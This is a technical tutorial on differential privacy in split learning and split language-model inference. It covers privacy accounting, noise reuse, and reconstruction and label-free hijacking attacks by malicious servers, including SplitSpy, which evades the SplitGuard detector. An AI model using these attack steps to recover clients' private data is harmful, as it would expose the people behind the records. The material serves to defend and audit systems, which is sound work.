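Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, analyse two tools for this. A privacy filter has a fixed budget and halts permanently before giving any answer that would push the total loss over it. A privacy odometer only reports an upper bound on the loss so far. Earlier composition theorems generally fixed the privacy parameters in advance, while a filter lets the adversary choose each step's parameters, and the number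 of steps, as it goes. Haney and colleagues prove that a filter valid for mechanisms that give single answers remains valid when the adversary interleaves questions to several interactive mechanisms.

For the digit client, a filter can be a single number for each image. A budget of 0.213 for the sum of η allows ten releases at σ = 9.7 and guarantees an ε of 3.3. After nine releases, the remaining 0.0213 allows one more at the same noise or four at σ = 19.4, because doubling σ divides η by four. The client doesn't reply to requests that would exceed the budget.

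The counter has to track each image separately, because a server that chooses the order of the data could request the same image in every batch, and 938 requests would look like one pass through the data. Haney and colleagues also point out that the software must be able to verify each mechanism's privacy loss before running it. In split learning, this means the client sets the clipping limit and the noise in its own code and ignores any values in the server's training configuration.

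Some messages are easy to leave out of the count:

- The client sends activations for validation records too, often at the end of every pass, and those records need the same noise and their own count.
- If the client trains several times to compare learning rates, all the runs draw on the same budget, including the runs whose models it discards.
- After training, a record that the client sends for a prediction is another release.

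The point at which the client stops training can reveal private information. In U-shaped split learning, the client computes the loss from its own labels. If it stops once that loss falls below a threshold, the length of the run depends on private data, and the server observes that length without any noise. The client can avoid this leak by stopping after a set number of passes or by using a stopping rule that depends only on messages already protected by noise.

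### Batches the server cannot guess

Many privacy calculations for training count far less than one full privacy loss per use of a record because they rely on privacy amplification by sampling. If the client draws each batch at random and keeps the choice secret, a record is probably absent from any given batch, and the server cannot tell whether it was there.

Mao and colleagues calculate the total privacy loss of their split learning defence by counting each step as γε, where γ is the share of the data in a batch, and applying the theorem of Dwork and colleagues to all T steps. For batches of 64 from 60,000 records, γ is 0.00107. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, their formula gives a total of about 0.52.

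That figure is too low even if the batches are secret. Sampling reduces the privacy loss of each step to ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)), which is close to γε only when ε is small. At ε = 1, the loss per step is 0.00183 rather than 0.00107, so the total is about 0.91.

If the batches are not secret, the reduction disappears. In 10,000 steps the client sends each record 10 or 11 times, so at ε = 1 each time the total can be 11. Batches are hard to keep secret in split learning. When one firm holds the features and another the labels, the two must match up their records beforehand, as Yang and colleagues assume, and both then know which person is behind each row. In the basic protocol the labels arrive in plaintext and can reveal that a batch contains a record of a rare class. Training code also usually shuffles the data and goes through all of it, so each record appears exactly once per pass, whereas the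 formula assumes independent random draws.

With many clients, the server often decides who trains next, so it knows which client was chosen. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) conclude in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that sampling is difficult to secure against a malicious server, because drawing participants at random takes complex protocols. A single client has an advantage because it can draw its own batches. It should still report its privacy loss without amplification from sampling unless it draws a fresh random batch at every step and sends nothing that identifies the records.

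### Several records from one person

A guarantee for one record is weaker for a person with several records. A hospital may hold five scans of the same patient, and a language model's training text may include hundreds of messages from one employee.

Das and Mishra give the general rule, known as group privacy. If a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record, then for m records ε becomes mε, and δ grows by a factor of (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The digit client's ε is 3.3 after ten passes. If five of its images came from the same person, the rule would give an ε of about 17 and a δ above 1, which provides no privacy guarantee.

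Counting the releases directly gives a much tighter bound. Five images over ten passes make 50 releases, each at most 2 apart, so the total η is 1.06 and ε is about 8.1 at the original δ. The rule is more pessimistic because it uses only ε and δ, not the shape of the noise. The direct count requires either a frozen f or DP-SGD that also accounts for all five gradients. A client that cannot tell which records belong to the same person has to set a cautious upper limit on the number of records per person.

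### Fresh noise and repeated rounds

Kairouz and colleagues set few conditions for the composition experiment, but one is that each access uses independent randomness. A client that breaks this condition can lose its protection within two messages.

Suppose the client draws noise once for each image, stores it, and adds the same noise at every pass. A malicious server trains f until its output is nearly constant, so that the message consists of a known vector plus the noise. It subtracts the vector to recover the noise. It then trains f to produce informative output again, subtracts the noise from the next message, and reads the clipped activations exactly, regardless of the size of σ.

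Reusing a stored value is safe only if the client stores the noised result and resends it unchanged. Yang and colleagues can reuse their random draw because it hides a label that never changes. Activations change whenever f does, so each new version needs new noise. If the server claims that a message got lost, the client should resend the copy it saved, because running the image through f again with fresh noise would be another release.

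Some recent training methods deliberately reuse noise. DP-FTRL, a method for federated learning, correlates the noise it adds to each round's combined update with the noise from earlier rounds. Much of the noise then cancels over the run, so the model is more accurate for the same ε. This works only if nobody sees two different results with the same noise.

Takagi and Hasegawa describe how a malicious server could arrange exactly that. Imagine that a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the server's operator cannot look into, adds up the clients' updates and adds the noise. The server copies the saved state of this environment and runs the same round twice:

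1. The first copy combines the update of a targeted client with updates from accounts the server controls, all of which are zero.
2. The second copy combines only the zero updates from the server's own accounts.

Both results contain the same noise, so subtracting one from the other leaves the targeted client's update. The clients cannot detect the repetition, because a different group takes part each time. Forbidding saved states does not solve the problem, because the server can pretend the system crashed and secretly continue with accounts it controls. The extra rounds reveal more about the noise in earlier ones.

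The defence has a random group of clients check a proof of each round before the protected environment releases a result. A server could still cheat if the group consisted entirely of its own accounts, but the defence can make that chance as small as one in a hundred million, and adds it to δ. Having all the clients agree on every round would remove the chance, but would be impractical in a large system.

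The attack does not directly apply to a split learning client that draws its own noise independently for each message. The client also receives every request addressed to it, so it can keep its own record of what it has sent. But it can make the same mistake by accident if it runs on a virtual machine and someone restores an old snapshot, because the random number generator and the privacy counter may both return to an earlier state. The client would then reuse its noise with a different f and lose its record of earlier releases. It should keep the counter outside the snapshot and take new random seeds from the operating system after every restart.

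### Adding noise once and reusing the result

The client can avoid cumulative privacy loss by sending each record only once. In *Client-Cooperative Split Learning*, the data owner runs its records through a pretrained encoder once, and the computers that train the remaining layers reuse the noised activations in every pass. The paper gives avoiding cumulative loss as a reason for this design.

Training can continue for any number of passes without increasing ε, because post-processing a differentially private output does not weaken its guarantee. The paper assumes that trainers follow the protocol, but the guarantee for the activations does not need this assumption, because the data owner never receives a gradient. The encoder's weights also do not leak the private records, as long as its pretraining did not use them.

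If f is frozen, sending each image's activations once loses nothing compared with sending fresh activations at each pass. Suppose the digit client sent every image a hundred times with σ = 97. The server could average the copies, reducing the noise's standard deviation to 97/√100, or 9.7. One release at σ = 9.7 gives the server the same information for the same ε, with a hundredth of the traffic. Repeated sending makes sense only if f improves enough between passes to outweigh the extra noise.

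In this design, the encoder cannot learn from the task, so it has to suit the data from the start. The system also creates altered copies of records to fill its pseudo-labels. Each copy gets its own noise, so it is a separate release about the same original. If a record has one altered copy, its ε is twice the stated value, for example 4 instead of 2. The client could instead add noise first and make the copies from the noised activations, which would keep ε at the stated value.

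A single release also doesn't stop the server from averaging over different records. At a stated ε of 2, an attacker who grouped the noised activations of news articles still matched 83% of the true classes to their pseudo-labels for one of the two language models tested. Noise calibrated to one record does little to hide a pattern that thousands of articles share. The same attack matched no classes on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

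## Read what the final epsilon allows and what it costs

The digit client can report an ε of about 12 if it sends every image a hundred times. Converting ε into the chance that a server guesses something correctly makes it easier to judge whether that value is acceptable.

### From epsilon to a guess

Suppose the server knows that the client holds one of two images and considers both equally likely, so its odds are 1 to 1. Apart from the small allowance δ, the transcript can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. The server's guess is then right with probability at most

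(e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1),

a bound that Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) cite in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. It comes to 73% for ε = 1 and to more than 99.999% for ε = 12.

For Gaussian noise, the client can calculate exactly how likely the server's best possible guess is to be right. If the two vectors are as far apart as clipping allows, the total distance after k releases is 2C√k, and this guess is right with probability Φ(√k · C/σ). As before, this assumes that f is frozen or that the server sets its weights openly.

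| Times the client sends each image | ε | Success rate that ε alone permits | Best possible guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 73% | 54% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 96% | 63% |
| 100 | 12 | More than 99.999% | 85% |

The last two columns differ because ε describes rare draws of the noise. After a hundred releases, the privacy loss has a mean of about 2.1 and a standard deviation of about 2.1. In a typical run, the odds in favour of the true image rise to about 8 to 1, and in 15% of runs the noise makes the wrong image look more likely. The client has to report an ε of 12 because δ allows larger losses in only about one run in 100,000. Calculating a success rate from ε alone means assuming that the odds could move that far in every run.

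The 85% is an average, though, and the server can tell which of its guesses are most reliable. Suppose it has trained f to send all even digits to one vector and all odd digits to the opposite vector. For roughly one image in ten, the odds for the right answer exceed 100 to 1. Among 60,000 images, about two have odds above 30,000 to 1. A client that cares about its most exposed records has a reason to consider ε as well as the average.

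### Attributes and whole records

A server usually has to choose among more than two possibilities, such as which of ten digits an image shows or what number is on a licence plate. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, define reconstruction robustness for such cases. Their attacker knows the training algorithm and every record except one. The analyst decides what counts as success, for example recovering an image within a certain distance of the original or the correct value of one attribute, so attribute inference is a special case of reconstruction.

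Their bounds start from κ, the probability that the best blind guess succeeds before the attacker sees any output. If a mechanism is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the attacker succeeds with probability at most κ · e^ε. For Gaussian noise they give a different bound,

exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²),

where ρ is the sum of the average privacy losses η over the run and must be smaller than ln(1/κ).

A plate with four digits has 10,000 possible numbers, so κ is 1/10,000. With the digit client's ε of 12, the first formula gives about 16, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The second formula gives about 8% after a hundred releases.

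Kulynych and colleagues improve on this by using the whole trade-off between an attacker's two kinds of error. Let T(α) be the lowest rate of missed detections an attacker can achieve when distinguishing neighbouring datasets with a false-alarm rate of α. They prove that the chance of success is at most 1 − T(κ) for both attributes and whole records. For Gaussian noise, this bound equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + d/σ), where d is the total distance. With d = 20, the bound on the chance of reading the plate falls to about 5%.

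A client that clips can do better still. Every clipped vector lies within C of zero, so the client can compare its messages with pure noise, which halves the distance. The same argument then gives

Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √k · C/σ).

When κ = 1/2, this is the formula for guessing between two images. The table uses it with σ = 9.7 and C = 1.

| What the server wants to know | Blind guess | After 1 release | After 10 | After 100 |
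|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two images | 50% | 54% | 63% | 85% |
| Which of ten digits | 10% | 12% | 17% | 40% |
| Which of a hundred people | 1% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| A four-digit number | 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.035% | 0.36% |

The same comparison with pure noise shows that the messages carry at most kC²/(2σ²) nats of information on average, or about 0.77 bits per image after a hundred releases. Specifying the four digits on the plate takes 13.3 bits.

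These figures depend heavily on κ, which depends on what the server already knows. If the server has narrowed the plate down to ten candidates, the third row from the bottom applies and the server's chance of success can reach 40%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by assuming an attacker who knows too little. They propose reporting the largest possible gain over all values of κ. For the digit client, the server's chance of success can rise by at most 4 percentage points after one release, 13 after ten and 39 after a hundred.

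The paper's main example is the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard analysis allows an attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points, while the paper's bound allows 52. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the paper puts the gain below 0.001 points.

That last figure is correct but easy to misread. Guessing that nobody has the disease, without seeing the data, is right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy could rise by at most 0.01 percentage points even if the data revealed everything. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for a rare attribute. After a hundred releases from the digit client, a server willing to wrongly flag 1% of healthy people could flag up to 40% of those with the disease. A flagged person's chance of having it would then be about 1 in 250, forty times higher than before.

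### How close an attack can come to the bound

The server cannot raise any of these limits by steering f, but steering can bring the actual leakage closer to them. An honestly trained f might map two images to clipped vectors 0.5 apart, and the best guess between them after a hundred releases would be right 60% of the time. If the server trains f to push the two vectors 2 apart, that rate rises to the maximum of 85%. When the server has to guess which of ten digits an image shows, spacing the ten classes evenly around zero would let it guess correctly about 37% of the time, close to the limit of 40%.

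Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) measured this gap for DP-SGD in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*. Their attacker knows all the records except one, sees the noised gradient sum from every step, and has a shortlist of ten images that includes the missing one.

1. It subtracts the gradients of the records it knows from each noised sum, leaving the unknown record's gradient plus noise.
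2. For each image on the shortlist, it calculates the clipped gradient that the image would have produced at that step.
3. It multiplies the two vectors together, entry by entry, and adds up the results over all steps.
4. It picks the image with the highest total.

The researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained image classifier on CIFAR-10 and ran the attack at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The attack's success rate came very close to their theoretical upper bound each time. The older formula from Balle and colleagues gave no useful limit at ε = 10 or 100. In tests on MNIST, the new bound stayed fairly tight for ε below 10 and shortlists of up to 1,024 images, and became looser beyond that.

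An attack without a shortlist did far worse. It searched for an image whose gradients matched the noised ones, and began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Testing only this attack would have made ε = 100 look safe on CIFAR-10, even though the server might have had a shortlist.

Balle and colleagues had earlier trained a neural network to reconstruct the missing record from a finished classifier's weights. It produced good images from ordinary classifiers but failed on classifiers trained with differential privacy, even at large ε. At strong privacy levels, it produced realistic digits, but the wrong ones. A sharp reconstruction therefore has to be compared with the original before it counts as evidence of a leak.

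Hayes and colleagues also found that the same ε can carry different risks. They varied the share of the data in each batch over 100 steps, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4. With 1% of the data per batch, an attacker with a shortlist of ten could succeed at most 20% of the time, and their attack managed about 15%. With 99% per batch, the limit was 35% and their attack managed 32%. If a client publishes σ, C and the number of releases, others can work out the risk directly, which they can't do from ε alone.

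These audits tested the weight updates in DP-SGD, not activations. A split learning server could use much the same method on activations by comparing the noised vectors it received with the clipped vector each candidate would produce. This would require a good copy of f, which the server often has. A malicious server would also have an advantage over the attacker in the audits, because it could first train f to separate the candidates.

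### Bounds from Fisher information

Some researchers limit the size of the reconstruction error instead of the chance of a correct guess. Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the activations and calculate the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of the output responds to small changes in the input:

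I(x) = JᵀJ / σ².

Here J is the Jacobian of f at the record x, a matrix that lists how much each activation changes per unit change in each pixel. For an image with d pixels, the average squared error per pixel is at least

d / Tr(I) = d · σ² / ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. The bound holds for unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions would average out to the true image over many draws of the noise. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a bound of 1 or more means that such an attacker does no better than random guessing. In a test on MNIST, the attack's error never fell below the bound, even when the client sent 10,000 activations for an image of 784 pixels.

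The bound is useful for a given model, but J comes from the current f, which a malicious server can change. Suppose the client doesn't clip, σ is 9.7 and ‖J‖² is 784. The squared error is then at least 94 per pixel, so the noise hides the image. If the server trains f until every activation responds a thousand times as strongly and the client adds the same noise, the bound drops to 0.000094, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1% of the pixel range.

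Clipping stops this simple form of the attack. The Fisher information can still be large at some points, because a steep f can change from one clipped vector to its opposite when the pixels change only slightly. But clipping limits how far apart two outputs can be, so the server's chance of identifying a record stays below a bound set by C, σ and k. Against a malicious server, the client should rely on that bound, because the Fisher information describes only one model at one moment.

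Real attackers are also usually biased, since they know something about what images look like. For example, an attacker who knows the pixel range never has an average squared error above 1, whatever the bound. Maeng and colleagues tested an attacker that favoured smooth images on CIFAR-10 and found that the Fisher figure still tracked reconstruction quality. The attack failed at every cut they tried once the bound reached 10.

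Reaching that level sharply reduced accuracy at some cuts. With the cut in the middle of the network, enough noise for a bound of 10 reduced accuracy from 93.08% to 17.75%. Maeng and colleagues raised it to 86.93% by adding a layer that compresses the activations and a training penalty that keeps J small relative to the activations. With the cut after the first layer, the best accuracy was 13.57%. They tested a finished model and a server that followed the protocol. In split learning, a malicious server could send gradients that outweigh the penalty, as it can with a distance correlation penalty.

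Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, turn the same matrix into a measure of the attacker's uncertainty,

½ · ln((2πe)^d / det I).

This also changes with f. Making every activation ten times as responsive removes about 3.3 bits of uncertainty per pixel. Deng and colleagues calculate their figure for the "strongest" attacker, meaning the one that reconstructs best from a given f, so their analysis doesn't cover a server that chooses f. They prefer their measure to differential privacy partly because differential privacy is an inefficient defence against reconstruction. That objection is fair when the client trusts the server to follow the protocol, since blurring an image takes less noise than hiding which image it is.

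### The noise compared with the signal

The digit client adds noise with σ = 9.7 to each of 864 activations. The noise vector's length is about 9.7 · √864, or 285, while the clipped activations have length at most 1.

The same noise distorts the gradients in DP-SGD far less than it distorts the activations, because DP-SGD adds it once per batch. The example client model, a single convolution and a pooling layer, has 156 weights. Noise with σ = 9.7 on the sum of the clipped gradients has length 9.7 · √156, or about 121. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to 1.9 for a batch of 64 and 0.12 for a batch of 1,024, while the average gradient has length at most 1. Larger batches do not reduce the noise on the activations.

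The server can still learn from the noised activations by averaging over records. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so averaging the noised vectors of all the 7s reduces the length of the noise from 285 to about 3.7. That is still several times the longest possible signal, although the server's layers can learn to ignore many of the noise's directions. Averaging hundreds of thousands of 7s would reduce the noise's length to well below 1.

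Predictions for a single image have no such remedy. The ceiling on attribute inference also limits how accurately an honest server can classify the image. If all ten digits are equally common, no server can correctly identify the digit from one noised vector more than 12% of the time. To permit 90% accuracy, the client would have to lower σ to 0.39 or less, and Balle and Wang's exact test then gives an ε of about 34 for a single release. After training, the client can avoid this loss of accuracy by obtaining the server's layers and running the whole network itself, if its hardware allows.

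The client can at least avoid adding more noise than it needs. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD to classify the sentiment of short texts, and limited the rise in an attacker's chance of success to 15 percentage points. With the noise that an older bound required for this limit, accuracy was 52%. Their tighter bound required less noise, and accuracy reached 70%. The digit client could also choose its noise by limiting the attacker's chance of success. If it accepts a 60% chance that the attacker guesses correctly between two images after a hundred releases, it needs σ ≈ 40, for which the exact test gives an ε of about 2.

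### Language models with local noise

Recent tests on split language models show how hard it is to choose a good noise level. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies split inference, where a user's device runs the first five blocks of a trained model and the server runs the rest. The attack searches for input vectors that would reproduce the activations the server received, then replaces each vector with the nearest token. Without a defence, more than 98% of the recovered tokens were correct for most models. Recovering a 100-token prompt took about 40 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

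They then added Gaussian noise to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. With a variance of 0.1, 95% of the recovered tokens were still correct on a set of general questions. With a variance of 1, only 4% were correct, but the model's answers also stopped making sense. Asked why some people enjoy being scared by horror films, it replied with a passage about the value of an investment. On another small model, Falcon3-1B, even a variance of 1 left 79% of the recovered tokens correct. More noise protects text better, but you can't convert these variances into an ε without a fixed limit on the length of the activations.

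*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* compares defences during training, on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The client keeps the first and last blocks and the labels. One defence adds Gaussian noise to the activations. Another adds noise to each token's embedding (the vector that represents it) and replaces the token with the one whose embedding is closest to the result. The table gives results for Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank, sorted into 77 intents. Leakage is the overlap between the true words and the words recovered by BiSR, the attack that combines activations with gradients. A value of 1 means complete overlap.

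| Model and defence | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B before fine-tuning | 39% | – |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 64% | 0.999 |
| Noise on activations | 49% | 0.999 |
| Noise on embeddings | 51% | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning | 54% | – |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 71% | 0.967 |
| Noise on activations | 53% | 0.968 |
| Noise on embeddings | 62% | 0.958 |

The noise on the activations removed more than half of the 3-billion model's gain from fine-tuning and left the larger Llama model slightly worse than before fine-tuning. The noise hardly affected the leakage. The largest model, Ministral-3-14B, kept 85% accuracy on a similar task, compared with 87% without noise, but BiSR recovered all the words, probably because it also uses the gradients that the client returns, which noise on the activations does not cover.

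One defence adds noise to the activations without clipping them, so it has no valid ε. The other adds noise to the embeddings. It protects single tokens, and its guarantee weakens as the distance between two tokens grows, like that of the noise layer in SplitFed. The comparison draws the length of the embedding noise from a distribution with rate ε · d, where d is the number of embedding dimensions, so the privacy loss per unit of distance is ε · d rather than ε. For these models d is in the thousands, so a stated ε of 1 would correspond to a loss of several thousand between tokens one unit apart.

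In SLDP-FT, Liu and colleagues choose another unit of protection, adding noise only to tokens that the method identifies as sensitive. This improves accuracy, but the ε then doesn't cover the remaining text, from which a reader may be able to infer the hidden words.

Other systems avoid the trade-off by letting the client use its knowledge of the noise it added. *SpliTEE* (2026) protects prompts by splitting a language model between a slow trusted processor and a fast graphics processor that follows the protocol but may try to read the data. The trusted processor adds noise scaled to the sensitivity of the operation, sends the noisy data to the graphics processor, and removes the noise from the result. For example, if the operation multiplies the input x by a matrix W, the graphics processor returns W(x + n), where n is the noise, and the trusted processor subtracts Wn to recover Wx, apart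 from rounding errors. These errors grow with the noise, so *SpliTEE* chooses ε to keep them too small to affect accuracy.

The same trick does not work for a long run of nonlinear layers, because the effect of the noise no longer separates from the signal. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) describes two systems that use a second model to correct the output. In Split-and-Denoise (SnD), the client sends noised embeddings, and a denoising model of six transformer layers estimates what the output would have been without noise. This model needs the clean embeddings and the noise as well as the noisy output, so the client has to run it. In InferDPT, the server generates text from an altered prompt, and a small language model on the user's side rewrites it using the original prompt.

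The bound on what a server can infer does not limit the accuracy of such systems, because the client adds information that the server never had. As the noise gets stronger, the server's output has less to do with the real prompt, and the small model on the client's hardware has to do more of the work.

The 2026 fine-tuning comparison also tests its own system, PrivPair, which replaces random noise with a small secret network on the client. This network distorts the activations before the client sends them, and a second network corrects what the server returns. On Banking77, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 62% accuracy, and BiSR recovered none of the words. But PrivPair has no ε, and the test assumes that the server follows the protocol and that the attacker cannot train its decoder on distorted activations. Even under these assumptions, BiSR reached an overlap of 0.27 in the hardest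 case, counselling conversations.

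## Test the system and limit what the server can do

The success rates in the last section hold only if the client's code does what the calculation assumes. The code might clip before a layer that rescales its output, reuse noise after a restart, or send validation records without noise. Gawron and Stubbings recommend attacking the system to catch such bugs. Their own experiment needed only small changes to the attack code that Pasquini and colleagues had published, and a rented machine with one mid-range graphics card.

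### Attack the system before relying on it

A client could test its own system with the hijacking attack as follows.

1. Run the attack with all noise switched off. If the server cannot reconstruct records even then, a later failure says nothing about the noise.
2. Switch on clipping and noise exactly as in the real system, and plot the reconstruction error against the number of iterations. If the error is still falling when the run ends, the run was too short, as Gawron and Stubbings found at ε = 10.
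3. Continue for at least as many passes as the privacy budget allows.
4. Repeat the attack with different public data. Records held back from the client's own collection give the server its best case. A related public dataset, or one with a class missing, is more realistic.
5. Let the server do everything the protocol permits, such as scaling up its forged gradients or choosing the batch size.

Reconstructed images are hard to compare with a value of ε, so the client should also run a guessing test. It picks two images, trains on one chosen by coin toss, and lets the server steer f to work out which one was used. If the client claims ε = 1 for the whole run, the server can guess correctly at most 73% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, the standard error of that rate is about 1.4 percentage points, so an 80% success rate would refute the claim. A claim of ε = 12 allows almost perfect guessing,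 so this test can't refute it, and a successful attack shows only that the guarantee is weak.

If the server recovers sharp images despite a small stated ε, the client has probably added noise to the wrong message or miscalculated how much to add. Fu, Ma and colleagues tested misplaced noise in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (NDSS 2023) by repeating the hijacking attack on clients that used DP-SGD but sent their activations without noise. At ε = 0.5, the accuracy of an honestly trained model fell from 99.8% to 91.5% on MNIST and from 83.4% to 66.0% on CIFAR-10. The server could still reconstruct private images after 100,000 steps, although less clearly than at ε = 10.

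A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the attack may simply not suit the client's network. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, found that hijacking failed when the client model consisted only of fully connected layers, without the convolutions common in image networks. They explain this with a client that has a single linear layer, f(x) = xW. If the client rotates every record by an orthogonal matrix U and starts from the weights UᵀW, it sends the same activations:

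(xU)(UᵀW) = xW.

Ordinary gradient descent preserves this equality at every step. Therefore, even if the server sends arbitrary vectors in place of gradients, it cannot tell the true records from rotated ones unless it already knows something about what the records look like.

This is not a privacy guarantee. A hijacking server has public data that shows how the records look. Rotation also preserves the distances between records, so the server could find near-duplicates or group similar records. The experimental result may not generalize either. The MNIST client model that Mao and colleagues list is also fully connected, and their attack reconstructed digits accurately when the client had no defence.

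Semenov and colleagues also criticise the use of squared error to score attacks, since it often doesn't match human judgement. They suggest the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how closely a set of images resembles a set of real ones. An attack can score well on this measure with realistic images of the wrong person, so a privacy test should also check whether each reconstruction is closer to its own original than to the client's other records.

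### Noised activations under hijacking

Mao and colleagues, unlike Gawron and Stubbings, tested hijacking against noise added to the activations themselves. In their setting, two firms hold different features of the same records, and the firm with the labels acts as the server. For MNIST, each firm holds half of every image.

The client replaces its last ReLU function with a randomised version called R³eLU. This function keeps the K largest activations and caps each at C. For each activation, it then randomly either outputs zero or adds Laplace noise of scale 2KC/ε₁ and sets any negative result to zero. The probability of keeping an activation is slightly above one half and highest for the largest activations. Half of the stated ε goes to the random zeroing and half to the noise, so ε₁ = ε/2.

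The table gives the average squared error of the server's reconstructions. MovieLens is a collection of film ratings and BookCrossing is a collection of book ratings, both with features such as the user's age.

| Stated ε | MNIST | MovieLens | BookCrossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0206 | 0.00027 | 0.00024 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 0.098 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
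| 0.1 | 1.98 | 456 | 500 |

The attack failed on MNIST at every ε, and the researchers conclude that a relatively high ε is enough to protect images. For the recommendation data, they suggest a lower ε, such as 1. The MNIST model's accuracy was 98.00% without a defence, 94.12% at ε = 4 and 76.60% at ε = 1.

These results are good evidence that noise on the activations can stop the standard attack, but they don't show which ε is safe. On the usual pixel scales, a server that returned the same grey square for every image would have an error of about 1 or less. An error of 1.9 means the attack failed completely, and it failed almost equally at ε = 0.1 and ε = 8. A better attacker might still fail at ε = 0.1 but succeed at ε = 8.

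The errors on the ratings data have a similar problem. They roughly quadruple each time ε halves, as the variance of Laplace noise does, which suggests the decoder was passing the noise straight into its output. An error of 456 on MovieLens is far worse than the 0.24 from a weaker attack on the same data against an undefended client. A server could do better by ignoring the activations and guessing an average user's ratings.

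The accuracy figures are surprising too. The MNIST client sends 64 numbers per image, so K is 32 and, with C = 10, the sensitivity is 640. If ε = 4 applied to each message, the noise would have a scale of 320, while the activations are at most 10. The server averages the client's numbers with its own, so noise of that size should make the result nearly useless. The experiments may have added less noise than the formula requires. The total ε is also calculated with an overly generous allowance for random batches, and the client still updates its weights from raw records. The attack's failure therefore does not confirm the stated guarantee.

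### Detecting forged gradients

A client might try to detect the hijacking, for example by training a small classifier on its own activations and stopping if the classifier does badly. In *SplitGuard*, a one-layer classifier reached 92.13% accuracy on MNIST when the server was honest and 91.54% when the server had trained f on random labels. The check fails because activations that reveal the input also reveal the class.

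The method in *SplitGuard* relies on the fact that the hijacking loss does not contain the labels. In about one batch in ten, the client assigns random labels and later discards the resulting update. If the server is honest, the gradients for these fake batches are longer than normal and point in other directions. If the server is hijacking f, they look like any others. The client puts the fake gradients in a set F and the regular ones in R, and splits R at random into R₁ and R₂. It then computes

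S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)],

where θ is the angle between the sums of two sets and d is the difference between their average lengths. The second product estimates how much two sets would differ by chance. The client rescales S to between 0 and 1 and treats values below 0.9 as suspicious.

The researchers tested several rules for detecting an attack, each on 100 attacks and 100 honest runs. Every rule caught every attack within the first pass through the data. The table gives the share of honest runs that set off a false alarm and the average number of batches before detection.

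| Rule for raising the alarm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any low score after an early batch | 1%, about 15 batches | 20%, about 86 | 90%, about 94 |
| Low average over the last ten scores | 0%, about 131 | 29%, about 156 | 75%, about 109 |
| Majority vote over groups of five scores | 0%, about 516 | 2%, about 547 | 11%, about 508 |

Hijacking takes about 1,000 iterations to reconstruct MNIST accurately, so the fastest detection rule leaves the server with little more than random noise. The voting rule gives the server about half the time it needs. By then, its reconstructed images still lacked distinguishing features on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but were clearer on the two simpler datasets. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 24.16 seconds with the detector and 19.73 without it, and final accuracy hardly changed.

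The method also caught a server that averaged the hijacking loss with the real one. But Fu and colleagues showed that a server can evade it by finding the fake labels. In their attack, SplitSpy, the server trains an honest copy of its layers alongside the attack, with 20 rounds of updates for each batch it receives. It marks as fake the labels that the copy predicts worst, between 10% and 40% of them depending on the copy's accuracy, and returns genuine gradients for those records. SplitSpy's scores fell in the same range as those from honest training. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions had errors of 0.155 to 0.180, against 0.525 for an ordinary hijacking attack that the detector stopped.

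For U-shaped split learning, where the server has no labels, Fu and colleagues propose but do not test a version of the attack in which the server first infers the labels from the returned gradients. The inference attack they would use reached 97.5% accuracy after a full pass through the data, and *SplitGuard* detected ordinary hijacking earlier than that. Keeping the labels at the client may therefore make the detector harder to evade.

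#### Comparing gradients within and between classes

Fu and colleagues' own detector, the Gradients Scrutinizer, uses no fake labels that a server could spot. The client compares the direction of the gradients it receives for pairs of records in the same batch. In honest training of a classifier, two 7s tend to produce more similar gradients than a 7 and a 1. Under hijacking, the difference should largely vanish, because the discriminator does not use labels. The client combines three measures:

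- the gap between the average similarity of same-class pairs and that of different-class pairs;
- how much the two averages fluctuate around a smooth curve, since adversarial training is less stable;
- how far the two ranges of similarities overlap.

The client starts checking at step 50 and bases its decision on a window of ten steps. It detected hijacking at step 59 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the server's reconstruction error was 0.533 at that point, compared with 0.172 if the attack ran to the end. The client also detected the SplitSpy attack.

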